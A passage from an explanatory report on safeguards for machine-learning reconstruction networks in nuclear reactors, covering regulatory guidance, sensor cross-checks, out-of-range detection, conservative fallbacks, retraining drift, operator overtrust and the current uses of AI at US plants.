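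The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies machine-learning systems by their role. Its 2024 concept paper separates systems that assist a person, systems that work in a team with a person, and more advanced automation, and it gives detailed guidance only for the first two. Developers have to define the operating conditions the system is designed for and monitor whether it stays within them. A reconstruction network would need the same kind of definition, covering loop flows, power levels and which sensors are working instead of weather and airspace.

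In 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published guidance on the credibility of computational models used in medical device submissions. The FDA expects more evidence when the model has more influence on a decision and when a wrong decision could do more harm. The guidance covers physics-based models, not stand-alone machine learning, but both criteria suit the DNBR example. If a scale-model test supported the lower penalty by itself, the network would have less influence on the decision and would need less supporting evidence.

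### Withholding a sensor to check the model

An operator can check a reconstruction by leaving out one sensor, estimating its reading from the others and comparing the estimate with the measured reading. Repeating this for each sensor in turn tests the reconstruction continuously without extra instruments.

A lower alarm threshold catches smaller errors but causes more false alarms. Suppose 65 thermocouples each undergo this test once a minute, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 kelvin. An alarm at 3 kelvin would go off falsely about every six minutes, and operators would soon ignore it. An alarm at 5 kelvin would go off falsely about every 19 days, but a thermocouple could then read almost 5 kelvin too low without triggering it. If the true temperature rise were 35 kelvin, that error would make the inferred flow about 17% too high. Waiting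 for several large errors in a row allows a lower threshold but delays the warning.

Withholding a sensor tests the model only where there are sensors, and only for the quantity they measure, so even a perfect result can be misleading. In the four-point example, the readings at points 1 and 3 predict each other exactly, but the reconstruction is wrong at points 2 and 4.

### Detecting readings outside the training range

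NRC reviewers check that an analysis code stops with an error message if an input lies outside its acceptable range, or that staff have procedures that serve the same purpose. For a network, checking each reading separately is not enough, because an unusual combination can consist of ordinary values. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance d:

d² = (y − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (y − m)

Here y is the list of readings, m is their average in the training data, and C is their covariance matrix, which records how much the readings vary and how closely they move together. Suppose two thermocouples each have a standard deviation of 5 kelvin and a correlation of 0.98. If both read 5 kelvin above average, d is 1.0, which is unremarkable. If one reads 5 kelvin above and the other 5 kelvin below, d is 10, although each reading is still only 5 kelvin from its average.

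A large distance indicates that the network is working outside the range of its training data, but an unfamiliar flow can also produce a small distance, because a blockage or vortex may barely change the readings. The check also tends to reject the network's output during an unfamiliar accident, when operators might most want that output.

### Falling back to a conservative value

When a check fails, the plant needs a safe value to use instead, which in the DNBR example would be the original 5% penalty. Returning to that penalty is easy only if the plant has not used the extra margin. Suppose the NRC had accepted a 3.5% penalty and the owner had raised the power until the usable DNBR was 1.31. Restoring the 5% penalty would lower the usable DNBR to 1.29, below the limit of 1.30, so operators would have to reduce power.

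A conventional program can also limit what the network is able to change. The CNSC, ONR and NRC suggest such limits as a way to place trust in the whole system instead of in the AI. For cooling, the program could use

u_used = min(û, u_safe)

where û is the network's estimate of the flow and u_safe is the flow in the existing safety analysis. The network could then make the plant more cautious but never less. This removes most of the danger from overestimates, but it also means that the network can't justify a smaller penalty. Underestimates could still cause needless power reductions.

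### Controlling retraining

Retraining can make a network treat a fault as normal. Suppose a thermocouple drifts down by 0.1 kelvin a month and staff retrain the network every month on recent readings. The thermocouple's reading then differs from the network's prediction by only about 0.1 kelvin, far too little to trigger an alarm. After 20 months the thermocouple reads 2 kelvin too low, enough to overstate the flow by 6% in the earlier heat balance.

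The plant should keep the working version of the model fixed, test any replacement on the same protected set of cases and keep the old version available. Staff should also check the sensors' calibration before using their readings to train the model. Riva and colleagues point out that SHRED's short training time makes it easier to deploy offline, which reduces the risk of a cyber attack.

Operators can weaken all these safeguards by trusting the network too much. The CNSC, ONR and NRC warn that people may stop checking a system that usually works, and so stop being an effective backup. They suggest showing the uncertainty on the display, adding alarms for questionable performance and training operators to recognise failures. Trials in a control-room simulator could include a wrong but plausible reconstruction to measure how often operators notice it.

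### The dispute over opaque models in safety functions

Riva and colleagues see a role for SHRED in licensing advanced reactors as well as in monitoring, citing its accuracy in normal operation and the confidence intervals it provides. To support its use beyond normal operation, they cite earlier simulations of accidents in a molten-salt reactor. They are still studying accidents in the Pavia reactor. *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a review co-written by researchers at the French utility EDF, also describes core monitoring and digital twins as promising uses, but concludes that models need to generalise better to new conditions.

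The case against opaque models starts from the established engineering principle that a safety system should be as simple as possible, so that people can analyse how it might fail. The CNSC, ONR and NRC say that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and that in some applications the consequences of failure may be so severe that using AI would be very hard to justify. The same network installed at several reactors could also fail at all of them for the same reason. The regulators do not rule out safety uses, and they allow that verification methods may improve.

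Testing alone is unlikely to show that a surrogate is reliable enough for a protection function. Suppose the function may fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 independent tests without a failure, since 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A surrogate can run these tests in minutes, but the result would apply only to accidents like the simulated ones.

In protection systems, the opponents have the stronger case, since a simple limit on a measured quantity is usually enough. Their argument is weaker against a network used as an extra monitor, provided that it can't delay a shutdown and that operators keep their other instruments. For licence analysis, opacity matters less if the applicant can reliably bound the error, but the DNBR example shows how hard that is with the measurements now available.

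### What plants use AI for today

In 2026 companies offered AI tools for paperwork to nearly all 94 US reactors, and most adopted them, according to excerpts from an October *IEEE Spectrum* report in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). Atomic Canyon's assistant NIVA became available to the whole fleet in August after a trial at plants run by Constellation Energy. A competitor, Nuclearn, says it has more than 65 US partners. Its software searches plant records, helps prepare documents for the government and finds how staff solved similar problems before. People oversee both companies' language models, which "don't go anywhere near power plant operations".

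Work on plant equipment has a longer history. The IAEA lists condition monitoring with neural networks, fault diagnosis and maintenance planning as classic applications that have been researched for several decades. It says moving from research to operation is difficult because of limited data, the industry's cautious safety culture, regulatory readiness and the need for a business case.

In September 2026, Patel reported in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* that Purdue University engineers had adjusted a research reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, a first for the United States. This kind of automation does not require AI, because a controller can follow fixed rules. Commercial interest is likely to come from microreactor developers, who hope to run their reactors with few staff. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes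 New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, the NRC asked for comments on remote and autonomous operation when it proposed rules for these reactors.
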